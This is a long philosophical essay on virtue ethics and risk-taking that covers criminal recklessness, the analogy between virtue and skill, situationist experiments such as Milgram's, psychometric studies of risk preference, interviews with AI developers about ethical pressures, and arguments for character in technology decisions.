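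A burglar can be cautious, prudent and cool in a crisis. But he lacks the justice that would make him consider who bears the danger and whether they have agreed to it, and he lacks any care for them. Some philosophers deny that he is brave, because they think nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. Julia Annas defends this view in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). In a review of the book, Stonestreet finds it hard not to call a daring criminal brave, and worries that Annas departs from the everyday ideas about virtue that she set out to explain. Whether or not we call the burglar brave, someone can clearly be very good at handling danger without being any good at deciding who should be exposed to it.

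### Recklessness in character and in law

We call people reckless when they habitually take risks without enough reason or enough regard for others. In American criminal law, the word describes a state of mind during a particular act. The best-known definition is in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". His disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and what he knew.

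Jurors who apply this definition reason somewhat like virtue ethicists. They must consider why the defendant took the risk as well as how large it was, and they compare him with an imagined person. But that person need only be law-abiding, not virtuous, and the defendant is reckless only if his conduct departs grossly from hers. A surgeon who is slightly too hasty isn't legally reckless, though a virtue ethicist could still fault her.

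In law, recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. The driver who sets off on worn tyres without thinking about them is at most negligent under the Code, because he should have been aware of the danger but wasn't. If he never thinks about his tyres because he doesn't care about other people's safety, he shows much the same lack of regard as someone who takes the risk knowingly. A virtue ethicist can say that he has a serious fault without calling it recklessness.

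The low-risk version of Russian roulette seems to escape the definition, since a one-in-a-million chance of death is hardly "substantial". The Code partly provides for this by making it an offence to endanger someone recklessly even if no harm results, and by requiring courts to presume recklessness when a person knowingly points a firearm at somebody, whether or not he believes it is loaded. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan go further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), arguing that the size of the risk shouldn't be a separate requirement. On their view, a person can be reckless in imposing a small risk if his reasons are bad enough, which is close to what Athanassoulis and Ross think about the roulette player.

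The biggest difference is in how past conduct can be used. American prosecutors generally may not argue that a defendant probably acted recklessly this time because he is a reckless man. That restriction is sensible when a court is deciding whether to imprison someone for a particular act, but it would be strange for a ferry company to ignore a candidate's history of recklessness when choosing a captain.

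### One risk in a pattern

In *Risk and Virtue Ethics*, Ross and Athanassoulis (2012) treat a person's record of risk-taking as central. They argue that each risk she takes is part of a pattern rather than an isolated event, and that the pattern arises from the settled dispositions that make up her character. She develops these dispositions over time, through an education that includes habituation, active reflection and what they call "reflective self-modification".

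Curzer (2023) shows how much a person has to learn even for a modest virtue such as good temper. The learner must recognise insults reliably, judge how serious they are, work out a fitting response, want to respond that way and then do it. The learner must also feel the right amount of anger for the right length of time, and not take it out on his children. Curzer compares this with learning a skill, since both take a very long time.

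His list is easy to adapt to risk. Suppose that Anna trained under an engineer who stopped the test rig whenever a reading surprised him. At first she stopped it only because he did. After a year she noticed odd readings before he did, could often tell a loose wire from a worn bearing, and no longer resented the delay. Then one Friday she saw a strange reading and kept the test running. On Monday she asked herself why, realised she had wanted to catch a train, and decided never again to start a long test on a Friday afternoon. Her year at the rig was habituation, and her new rule seems to be an example of what Ross and Athanassoulis mean by self-modification.

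Aristotle pointed out that people become both good and bad builders by building. In the same way, a trainee whose supervisor ignores strange readings, and whose machines happen not to fail, learns by practice to ignore them too, and will come to regard the habit as experience.

This emphasis on patterns is more plausible than their earlier willingness to judge the roulette player's character by a single game. Psychologists dispute how stable such patterns are.

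### The need to learn and the drive to aspire

Anna could have copied her supervisor for thirty years without understanding him. To explain why this wouldn't have been enough, Annas compares virtue with practical skills such as playing tennis or the piano. She says that both involve "the need to learn" and "the drive to aspire". As Stonestreet explains, the learner has to grasp the reasons for what her teachers do. Otherwise she won't know what to do in a situation they never showed her.

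A ferry captain, for example, may have learned from an older one never to sail in winds above a certain force. If he knows only the rule, he will sail in a slightly lighter wind even when the lorries on the car deck are badly secured, but if he understands that the older captain was worried about the ship heeling over, he will stay in port.

The drive to aspire is the wish to become better at this. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, reports that for Annas the learner must want to learn the virtue and must come to understand what it is. He credits her with explaining how habituation can produce more than routine. A practised person no longer thinks through every step, but intelligence still guides what she does.

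This is why a virtue ethicist asks for more than compliance with a minimum. A captain who has obeyed every regulation may still have a lot to learn about the sea and about frightened passengers. The difference between complying and continuing to learn matters most where regulators haven't yet written any rules. But passengers need the minimum too, because they can't check how sincerely a captain wants to improve. They would probably rather sail with a complacent captain who secures the lorries than with an earnest one who forgets.

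An ideal can also be too high to be useful. In a separate paper, Curzer (2023) objects to treating virtue as ideal virtue, because then nobody would be virtuous. We ordinarily call someone courageous if he handles physical risk well, even though he could improve and is hopeless with money. Russell (2023) doubts the value of constructing an ideal of moral maturity before looking for a way to reach it, since a psychologist may reply that people can't reach it from where they are. He would start with the improvements open to them. For risk, this seems much the better approach, because a man who never thinks about his tyres can start doing so even though nobody knows what a perfect risk-taker would do about every danger.

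The comparison between virtue and skill has limits. One standard objection, listed in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, is that deliberate mistakes count against a person's virtue but not her skill. A flying instructor who stalls an aircraft on purpose to show a student what happens is no worse a pilot for it, but someone who takes a callous risk on purpose is a worse person. A professional gambler may also be superb at estimating odds and still bet the money his children need for food.

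### Should an overconfident person copy a virtuous one?

Robert Johnson based his objection to virtue ethics on the fact that learners often can't do what experts do, and sometimes shouldn't try. Suppose that Nadia, one of Anna's colleagues, has kept a record of her predictions for several years. When she was 95% sure that a part would pass a test, it passed only 80% of the time, so parts failed four times as often as she expected. She has tried to become less sure of herself but can't, so she asks her employer to forbid her to start any test on patients without an outside reviewer's approval, and to give her no power to overrule the reviewer.

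Nadia seems to be doing the right thing, and it is rather admirable. But Johnson's argument, applied to her, goes like this:

1. An act is right only if a fully virtuous person would characteristically do it in the same circumstances.
2. A fully virtuous person isn't overconfident, so she would never be in Nadia's circumstances and would never need to bind herself in this way.
3. So what Nadia does isn't right.

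Johnson thinks the conclusion is plainly false and blames the first premise, Hursthouse's account of right action. His example is a habitual liar who writes down her lies in order to stop telling them. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, add the example of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he couldn't resist the sirens. A review of Johnson's later book on self-improvement, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, restates the underlying thought that a fully developed person wouldn't be disposed to develop her capacities.

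Even the best engineers want outside review, because they know they are fallible. But this doesn't explain why Nadia also gives up her power to overrule objections. A virtuous engineer wouldn't need to do that, because she would listen to a good objection.

The problem also arises in the other direction. Nieswandt and Hlobil mention Gary Watson's example of a bad-tempered squash player. A virtuous player would shake hands with his opponent, but this one shouldn't, because he couldn't control his anger. Similarly, Anna may be right to trust her first impression of a faulty sensor, while Nadia would be wrong to copy her. This may be the more serious worry in work that endangers other people, since beginners naturally admire experts' confidence and can imitate it long before they have the skill to justify it.

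Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, replies to Johnson by defining right action by the virtuous person's reasons rather than her acts. A virtuous engineer cares about her patients and about maintaining her own character. Nadia can act for the same reasons, even though they lead her to do something different. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, objects that people can share a reason and act very differently. In the television series *Dexter*, a police detective and her stepbrother, a serial killer who hunts unpunished criminals, both want justice and a safer city. If we describe reasons this loosely, we will count too many acts as right, but if we describe them exactly, Nadia probably won't share them with someone who has no overconfidence to correct.

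One of McAleer's own solutions is to define wrong acts as those that a fully vicious person would characteristically do. Such a person wouldn't try to improve, so it is wrong not to try. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that nobody could be fully vicious, since nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same thing at the same time. Nadia's case suggests another difficulty. A thoroughly selfish engineer might be delighted to have a reviewer with the final word, because she could blame the reviewer if a patient died. On McAleer's definition, it would then be wrong for Nadia to ask for such a reviewer.

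He also suggests that some acts are wrong but good to do, as when someone who smokes two packs a day cuts down to half a pack. This description is natural for the smoker, whose remaining cigarettes are still bad for him, but it doesn't suit Nadia, because there is nothing wrong with what she asks for.

In their own reply, Nieswandt and Hlobil argue that Johnson's idea of a fully virtuous person is too narrow. A body isn't fully healthy unless it is disposed to make antibodies if it catches a disease, even if it never catches one. In the same way, a fully virtuous person is disposed to seek advice, avoid temptation and repair her character if she ever loses some of her virtue. They compare her to an ideal car, which still has a spare tyre. So we should ask what someone who is actually virtuous would do if she found herself in Nadia's position, perhaps no longer fully virtuous, and the answer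 is that she would bind herself.

This answers Johnson's argument as he states it, but it is less clear that the disposition would work for overconfidence. Someone who loses her temperance usually notices, because she keeps eating the ice cream, whereas someone who becomes overconfident thinks her judgement is excellent and so is unlikely to look for help. Nieswandt and Hlobil can say that binding herself would still be right for her, as long as she could reach that decision by good reasoning from what she believes. But she can do so only if she has some evidence of her overconfidence, and most people haven't kept records like Nadia's.

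Aristotle didn't expect learners to imitate virtuous people in everything. He advised us to find out which errors we are prone to and pull ourselves in the opposite direction, as people do when they straighten bent sticks. Nadia is following this advice. He also recommended steering away from whichever extreme is more opposed to the virtue, which McAleer takes to mean that we should aim to be rash rather than cowardly. That may be good advice for a timid soldier, but it is bad advice for somebody who makes decisions about other people's safety, because those people will suffer the consequences of her rashness.

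### Learning without feedback

Nadia learned that she was overconfident because the parts she makes predictions about pass or fail every week. Expert intuition also depends on this kind of feedback, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters, nurses and other experts whose quick judgements are often very good. They agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the situations she deals with are regular enough to contain reliable cues, and she has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Her confidence is not a good guide, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

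In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than he expected, so he ordered his men out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein argues that he had seen enough fires to notice that this one was unusual, although he couldn't say why. The case fits the comparison between virtue and skill, but it is awkward for Annas, who expects a skilled person to be able to explain her decision afterwards.

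Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them, and each correct prediction made him more confident.

Catastrophes are too rare to give people much practice. Suppose a manager runs a chemical process for thirty years with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly explosion each year. She has a 97% chance of never seeing one (0.999^30). If the process were ten times as dangerous, she would still have a 74% chance of never seeing one. Her clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely with the safer process as with the more dangerous one. If she began her career thinking the two were equally probable, she should retire only about 57% confident that she had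 been running the safer one. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, she would have to work for about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing an explosion.

Meanwhile she gets plenty of feedback about other things. Each time she postpones an inspection, she saves money, her superiors are pleased and nothing explodes. Through habituation she learns to postpone inspections. She may come to resemble Aristotle's optimistic soldier, who was confident because he had won so often. This is a serious problem for Ross and Athanassoulis, because ordinary experience can make a person worse at judging the risks for which good judgement matters most.

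### Near misses, simulators and old cases

A manager may see dozens of small leaks and never an explosion. If she treats each leak as a warning, she can learn a good deal without anyone dying. But people often learn the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. People also judged a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck more favourably than one who had made the same decisions and failed. Whether a near miss improves a manager's judgement thus depends on how she describes it. She is likely to look for the cause if she tells herself "we needed the safety valve", but not if she tells herself "the safety valve worked", though both may be true. She therefore already needs some situational appreciation to gain more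 of it from the experience.

Simulators give people repeated practice at emergencies they will probably never meet. An airline pilot can practise an engine failure several times in a morning and find out at once whether she responded well. But pilots can practise only what somebody has thought of. When geese disabled both engines of an airliner soon after it left New York in 2009, the crew's training for a double engine failure had assumed high altitude and time to work through a long checklist. They still landed safely on the Hudson River, so practice can carry over to a situation nobody rehearsed. However, they already knew how to fly and glide an aircraft, and it is harder to say what the equivalent skill would be for an entirely new kind of danger. Simulators also teach little about justice or care, because they put no passengers at risk.

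People can also study what happened to others. *Before Responsible Innovation* (Stone, van Grunsven and Marin, 2020) proposes a course in which engineering students spend several weeks on the history of one technology and one value. In its example, students investigate streetlights fitted with cameras and sensors, and learn that people have argued about lighting, safety and surveillance since the first public streetlights of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They collect past and present predictions about the technology, present a utopian and a dystopian view of it, and criticise the assumptions behind both. The course aims to make students more sensitive to the values at stake, more imaginative and more aware of the limits of what they know. The paper gives no data on whether the course improves students' judgement.

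Old predictions are promising teaching material, because they show students how wrong confident and intelligent people have been. Old disasters are less useful than they seem, because a student who knows that a ship sank will find the warnings obvious, whereas the captain had to pick them out from many other reports. Teachers could include voyages on which nothing went wrong and give students only the reports, so that they have to decide without knowing the outcome.

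Kahneman and Klein noticed that experts often don't know where their expertise ends. A virtue ethicist can treat knowing these limits as part of practical wisdom. People can practise this to some extent on ordinary matters by writing down their predictions and counting how many come true, as Nadia did. A manager who has done this for thirty years will have a fair idea of how far to trust her judgment about pumps, deliveries and repair times. She may still be far too sure about explosions, because she will never have recorded a prediction about one.

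## Does behaviour under risk depend on character or on circumstances?

Anna learned to stop the test rig at surprising readings while working under an engineer who did the same. A company that hires her will expect her to keep the habit, even if her new manager hates delays. Some philosophers think such expectations are usually mistaken. They use experiments in social psychology to defend situationism, the claim that circumstances explain behaviour better than broad character traits do.

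### The argument against character

The American philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman made the case in 1998 and 1999. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, sets out the argument they share, which goes roughly like this:

1. Character traits are broad dispositions that show themselves in many kinds of situation and help to explain what people do.
2. Experiments indicate that features of the situation explain what people do, and that broad dispositions don't.
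3. We have no reason to believe in a trait that explains no behaviour.
4. So there are no character traits in the ordinary sense.

If this is right, nobody is prudent or callous in the way virtue ethicists suppose, and trying to become virtuous is a waste of effort.

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, makes a weaker claim than this. He holds that differences in behaviour owe more to situations than to personality, that people rarely show the same trait when the situation changes, and that the same person has both good and bad dispositions. But he allows for "local" traits, which are stable over time as long as the situation stays much the same. Anna might reliably stop the rig on weekday mornings and leave it running on Fridays when she has a train to catch. Doris would accept both descriptions but wouldn't call her careful or careless overall.

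### Milgram's volunteers and the dime in the phone booth

The most famous evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a stranger an electric shock for every wrong answer in a learning test, raising the voltage each time. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks, but he protested and demanded to be let out. In the version Doris reports, 65% of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram asked other people how far they would go in the volunteers' place. On average they said about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought that at most 1 or 2% of people would continue to 450 volts.

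As far as they knew, these volunteers were putting a stranger at serious risk, and their only reason was that a man in charge insisted on it.

Researchers can't repeat the full experiment today for ethical reasons. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial repetition in which he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be released. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Milgram's main finding therefore seems sound. But a later analysis of Milgram's records found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the figure of 65% may overstate how many people would knowingly give the maximum shock.

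Doris opens with a much gentler experiment than Milgram's, by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. They left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers, then had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of each caller as they left. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her, compared with only one of the 25 who didn't. The experiment has replicated less well than Milgram's, although it looks like better evidence for situationism because a dime is so trivial. Two other teams tried the telephone experiment in the 1970s and found no such effect, while Isen and Levin found one again when they tested a different way of helping.

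There is good evidence that strong pressure changes what most people do, but much weaker evidence that tiny accidents do. Someone worried about dangerous technology should still take situationism seriously, because the people who make decisions about it face orders and deadlines.

### What virtue ethicists reply

Athanassoulis answered Harman in 2000 by pointing out that Aristotle describes two states of character between virtue and vice, continence and incontinence. An incontinent person knows what she ought to do but gives way to a contrary desire. Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they went on pressing the switches, as an Aristotelian would expect incontinent people to do. The results therefore give no reason to deny that the volunteers had characters.

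This is a good answer to Harman's conclusion that character doesn't exist. It is less useful to people who have to rely on the character of others, because what an incontinent person does depends on how much pressure others put on her. Athanassoulis and Harman could disagree about how to describe the volunteers and still make the same prediction about what the next volunteer would do.

Another reply is that full virtue is rare. DePaul argues that the experiments would hardly have troubled Plato, because they came out much as he would have predicted. In Milgram's experiment, 35% of the volunteers refused at some point, and a few of them may have been truly virtuous. Doris accepts that the experiments can't rule this out. But he objects that virtue ethicists attracted followers by offering a lifelike account of how people develop and why they act, and they lose that appeal if their account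 applies to hardly anyone.

How much the rarity of virtuous people matters depends on how we use the idea of a virtuous person. Athanassoulis and Ross use it as a standard for reasonable risks, and a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. But a hospital can't rely on staffing its operating theatres with virtuous people when there are hardly any.

A virtue ethicist might also say that virtue lies mainly in how a person sees things, and that pressure could change what she does without changing how she sees. Doris doubts that pressure leaves perception intact. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had failed to realise that the man needed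 help, rather than overriding a wish to help him. If haste can do this, it can also weaken the situational appreciation that Athanassoulis and Ross rely on.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objects that many experiments don't test the trait they are meant to. A child who pockets stray change may not think honesty is at issue, and a person who acts dishonestly may have an overriding moral reason. Montmarquet accepts the point about overriding reasons but not the one about how people see the situation, arguing that failing to notice a man in distress is itself a lack of virtue. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't always defend her character by saying she honestly didn't see that a reading was dangerous.

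Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, replies that good people don't have to be consistent in everything. Montmarquet calls perfection irrelevant, because Harman denies the much weaker claim that some people are noticeably more honest than others and behave differently because of it. Harman also argues that people habitually attribute to character what circumstances caused, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, finds good reasons to doubt that the error seen in laboratories pervades everyday judgements of others.

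### Many decisions and one decision

Distinguishing a person's average behaviour from any single act resolves part of the dispute. Doris notes that personality psychologists find broad trends when they add up many observations, although a leading defender of this method admits that predicting a particular act is "usually hopeless".

Suppose the care that engineers show in one decision has a correlation of 0.2 with the care they show in any other. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect match between two measurements, and 0 means no linear relation.) If r is that correlation and we average n decisions for each engineer, the correlation between one such average and another is

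nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 25 decisions in each average, the correlation is 5/5.8, or about 0.86. So an employer who has watched each engineer make 25 decisions can tell quite well which engineers will be more careful over the next 25. But the correlation between that record and the next single decision is only about 0.42, and however long she watches, it can't rise above the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.

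Virtue ethicists and situationists can therefore both be right about the same people. Character may be a fair guide to behaviour where safety depends on hundreds of routine inspections, but it is a much poorer guide to what somebody will do in a single crisis, such as when a well is leaking and managers at head office want it kept open.

### Is there a stable appetite for risk?

Psychologists have measured attitudes to risk much more thoroughly than they have measured courage or justice. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. For 22 of these, people reported how willing they were to take risks, and for eight they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from tasks such as choosing between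 lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

Answers to the questions about willingness to take risks correlated modestly with one another, at 0.20 on average. Results on the tasks hardly correlated with one another (0.08) or with the answers (0.06). People who took more risk in the balloon-pumping task were barely more likely than others to choose risky lotteries or to call themselves risk-takers.

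Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor, a tendency common to many of the measures, much like general intelligence in mental tests. Their statistical model explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and the general factor alone explained about 19%. The general factor was almost absent from the tasks. When 109 of the participants returned after six months, their scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for the questions about willingness and 0.46 for the tasks.

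One explanation for the gap is that the tasks are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything, but the gap remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for noise. Another is that people don't bring fixed preferences to the laboratory. Pedroni (2017) suggests that they may construct their preferences when a task requires them, which is close to what a situationist would expect. A sceptic could also say that the questions measure only a stable self-image. Stated willingness to take risks was more closely related to reported risky activities (0.13) than the tasks were (0.03), which counts against this view, but people reported those activities themselves, so the same self-image could have influenced both answers.

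A person's willingness to take risks also varies with the kind of risk. Alongside the general factor, Frey and colleagues found separate factors for health, money, recreation, traffic and work. A woman may climb cliffs at weekends and keep all her savings in the bank. In 2002 the psychologist Elke Weber and her colleagues studied financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, and found that such differences mostly reflected how dangerous and how rewarding people thought each activity was. People's attitude to the danger they perceived varied much less. To a virtue ethicist, this suggests that a person who seems inconsistent about risk may see different dangers and rewards in each situation, perhaps correctly.

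The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the share of the differences between people on each measure that was not random error. This share was 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported activities and only 0.25 for tasks. Among reported activities, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Agreement between different measures was low, and the researchers question whether all the measures capture the same thing.

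The figure for ethical risks shows that these answers tell us little about lasting differences between people, which is disappointing for anyone who wants to test job applicants. It doesn't show that people behave erratically when ethics is at stake, because the measures may be bad.

### Why an appetite for risk is not a virtue or a vice

Even a perfect measure of someone's general appetite for risk wouldn't show whether that person was reckless. A mountain rescuer and a drunk driver might both say truthfully that they are very willing to take risks. The questions psychologists use to measure this appetite mostly concern dangers that people choose for themselves, such as rafting, smoking or gambling, so the answers don't show what a person would do if the harm would fall on someone else.

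A low appetite for risk isn't a virtue either. A timid official might refuse every new medicine because she would be blamed for a death from an approved drug but not for a death from delay. She is reliably averse to risk, but her refusals harm patients who need those medicines.

A virtuous person's choices should vary with the reasons for and against a risk. She may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking her own leg on a ski slope but refuse to impose the same chance on a stranger. If psychologists recorded only the probabilities, she would look inconsistent. To test for virtue, they would have to hold the probability fixed and vary who might be hurt, whether those people had agreed, and whether there was a safer alternative. They would then check whether her choices changed when they should and stayed the same when only her bonus or her manager's tone of voice changed.

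Appetite for risk may still make virtue easier or harder to acquire. Frey and colleagues found that people with a greater general appetite for risk tended to be slightly less conscientious and less agreeable. A trainee with a strong taste for danger may therefore need to correct herself more than others do, much as Aristotle advised people to pull against their natural leanings, like someone straightening a bent stick. But her taste for danger doesn't determine what sort of engineer she will become.

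### What AI developers say about their work

Interviews with people who build AI systems give some evidence of how people behave under ordinary pressure. Between February and October 2022, one researcher interviewed 40 AI developers from around the world, recruited through LinkedIn, for about 45 minutes each. Only three said they were unaware of the ethical debates in their field, while 22 could describe particular problems, such as biased data, and ten gave more detailed accounts. In the previous five years, 27 had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with data or a model.

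They had little help with these doubts. Fifteen had turned to colleagues or said they would, eleven mentioned managers, and nine said they had nowhere to go. Only one would have asked the people the system affected, and nobody mentioned consulting a code of ethics. Eleven had received no training in ethics, and the others' workplace training mostly covered compliance with rules on research, privacy and data security.

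Many of the developers brought up obstacles to ethical judgement without being asked. They described a race to release products, the hours it took to get anything to work, and incentives that favoured profit and reputation. Four had known what was right but felt unable to do it, and three of them left their team or company.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out several steps of a task with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they had already called relevant to their product, explained the ranking, and worked through the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

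The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 user adoption and 11 regulatory compliance. They paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs. To explain why teams neglected safeguards, 22 cited engineering costs, 12 lost performance, 10 competing business priorities and 9 lack of time. Fifteen described risks they saw as partly or wholly someone else's responsibility. One said regulatory matters were "not really my concern".

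This is not clear evidence of bad character, because the same developers often gave more priority to a risk when they didn't yet understand how to control it, as a conscientious engineer should. Concern for the product can also protect other people. One developer prioritised leaks of personal data because clients worried about them, but this still protected the people whose data could have leaked.

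The interviews with both groups of developers are better evidence about what gets in the way than about how much difference a more virtuous developer would make. They seem to support the situationist, since people at different companies and on different teams described similar pressures. But the interviewers didn't measure anyone's character or compare the same developers under different conditions, and people have an obvious motive for blaming deadlines. Those who agreed to talk about ethics may also care about it more than most developers do, and everyone Lee and colleagues interviewed had addressed risks at a single company.

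### Choosing and changing one's circumstances

Montmarquet pays his bills on the first of each month, while his richer neighbour falls into debt by lavishing money on his mistresses. Montmarquet admits that he might behave rather similarly in the neighbour's position, but he thinks character helps to explain why he isn't in it. Experimenters remove this influence of character when they choose the situation for everybody.

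Doris recommends something similar, although he is sceptical about character. If a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away, Doris thinks you should decline by telephone the day before, when it is easier to act on your values, rather than count on staying faithful once the wine is open. Anna did much the same when she decided never to start a long test on a Friday afternoon, and Nadia went further by giving an outside reviewer the final word.

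This requires less of people than courage does. Anna doesn't have to be able to resist every pressure, as long as she makes her rules when she is calm and can't easily break them later. An employer can help by having engineers write down, before a test, the readings at which they will stop it.

People can avoid a dangerous situation only if they recognise it, and those who expected to stop at 150 volts would have seen no reason to stay away from Milgram's laboratory. Doris warns that a dangerous situation may look like an ordinary meeting. Alfano argues that calling people generous or hard-working can make them more so, which suggests that a manager should tell her engineers how careful they are. But Doris thinks that confidence in our own characters often puts us at risk. A manager could perhaps avoid this problem by praising the engineer who asked for a second opinion, so that her engineers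 come to see doubting themselves as part of being careful.

Many employees also can't choose their circumstances. One of the IBM developers depended on a tool with a security flaw that another team wouldn't prioritise, and his own team could only look for ways around it. An employee can leave, as three of the developers interviewed in 2022 left their teams or companies. Leaving ends her involvement but doesn't make the product safer, and her replacement may have fewer scruples. The people who set the deadlines and bonuses are best placed to change these circumstances, so a policy that relies on character should hold them to the highest standard.

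Colleagues, even junior ones, are part of an employee's circumstances. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers sat with the real volunteer and refused, one after the other, to continue. Only 4 of the 40 real volunteers went on to 450 volts. Even if virtue is rare, then, a company may gain a good deal from a few people who will refuse in front of others, though one may not be enough. When Burger had a single actor refuse, 63% of his volunteers were still ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% when nobody refused.

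## Why is virtue proposed for decisions about technology?

Milgram's volunteers could hear the man they believed they were hurting. People who develop a new technology usually can't, because the harm may come years later, to strangers, in a form that none of the developers imagined. Some philosophers and engineers think that character matters especially in such work. None of them states the argument in quite this form, but put together from several versions it goes like this:

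1. New technologies can cause serious harms that nobody can reliably forecast.
2. Rules about a new technology come late or leave gaps.
3. So somebody has to use discretion in deciding which risks to take.
4. How well people use discretion depends on their character.
5. So good decisions about new technology require people of good character.

### Harms that nobody can forecast

In *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, Ross and Athanassoulis accept the first premise. They argue that engineering projects are often new, last a long time and involve too many variables for anyone to predict the consequences exactly. Many other people depend on the results, so a failure can do great harm.

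The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops this premise further in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She says we live with "acute technosocial opacity", meaning that we can rarely foresee in detail what a new technology will do or which duties people will need once it exists. A consequentialist needs to know the effects, and a rule-follower needs to know the duties. Vallor therefore recommends twelve virtues that should help people whatever happens, including humility, courage, flexibility and practical wisdom.

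But even virtuous people can't foresee some harms. In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed two products that did enormous damage. One was leaded petrol. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself had recently been ill from it, yet he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The other was the first chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant, which replaced chemicals that could kill people if they leaked. Nobody suspected until the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. A more honest and careful man might have kept lead out of petrol, but he would probably have approved of the refrigerant.

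The first premise therefore supports virtue less than it seems to. Vallor's best reply is that people decide about a technology more than once. When the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, the manufacturers had to choose whether to investigate the warning or try to discredit it, and their honesty and humility mattered a great deal. This is a good reply, but it supports virtue more for responding to bad news than for predicting it.

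### Late rules and incomplete rules

The second premise is easier to illustrate. Steen, Sand and Van de Poel (2021), in *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation*, quote Richard Owen and colleagues, who point out that innovators are looking for something new, so there may be no regulations for what they find. Engineers revise their professional codes as their work changes, but according to *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, rapid technological and social change has made this difficult. In 1980 David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma. While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it to change it easily.

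Rules leave gaps even in old fields such as structural engineering. In *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics*, Schmidt (2014), an American structural engineer, notes that four of the technical codes governing his work fill nearly 4,000 pages but don't specify what he should build. Many of the figures engineers rely on are rules of thumb. For example, they typically divide a material's yield strength by 1.67 to find how much load a part may carry, and Schmidt's short explanation is that this usually works. He quotes David Elms's remark that if codes cover ordinary and foreseen failures, the designer's real task is to deal with the extraordinary ones.

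Schmidt goes too far in concluding that the trend towards ever more detailed codes is well-meaning but misguided. The figure of 1.67 protects people from careless engineers and from the mistakes of careful ones. Rules can also sometimes be made before anyone knows what the harm will be. The law on medicines, for example, requires a company to test a new drug before selling it, although no legislator knows what the tests will find.

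Companies also sometimes help prevent rules from being made. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, reports the complaint that large technology firms pay for ethics initiatives to avoid legislation. People who argue for discretion because there are no rules should be careful that their argument doesn't become a reason never to make any.

### Who has the discretion?

Even if somebody must use discretion, it needn't be the engineer, but Ross and Athanassoulis think that engineers have a special responsibility because of what engineering is for. They borrow Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a "practice", a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and with goods that people achieve by trying to meet them. A torturer may know a lot of anatomy, but he isn't practising medicine. Similarly, they say, someone who uses technical knowledge against human well-being isn't really doing engineering,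 whose chief good is safe and efficient innovation for people's benefit. Landmine designers and most of their colleagues would object that designing landmines is engineering.

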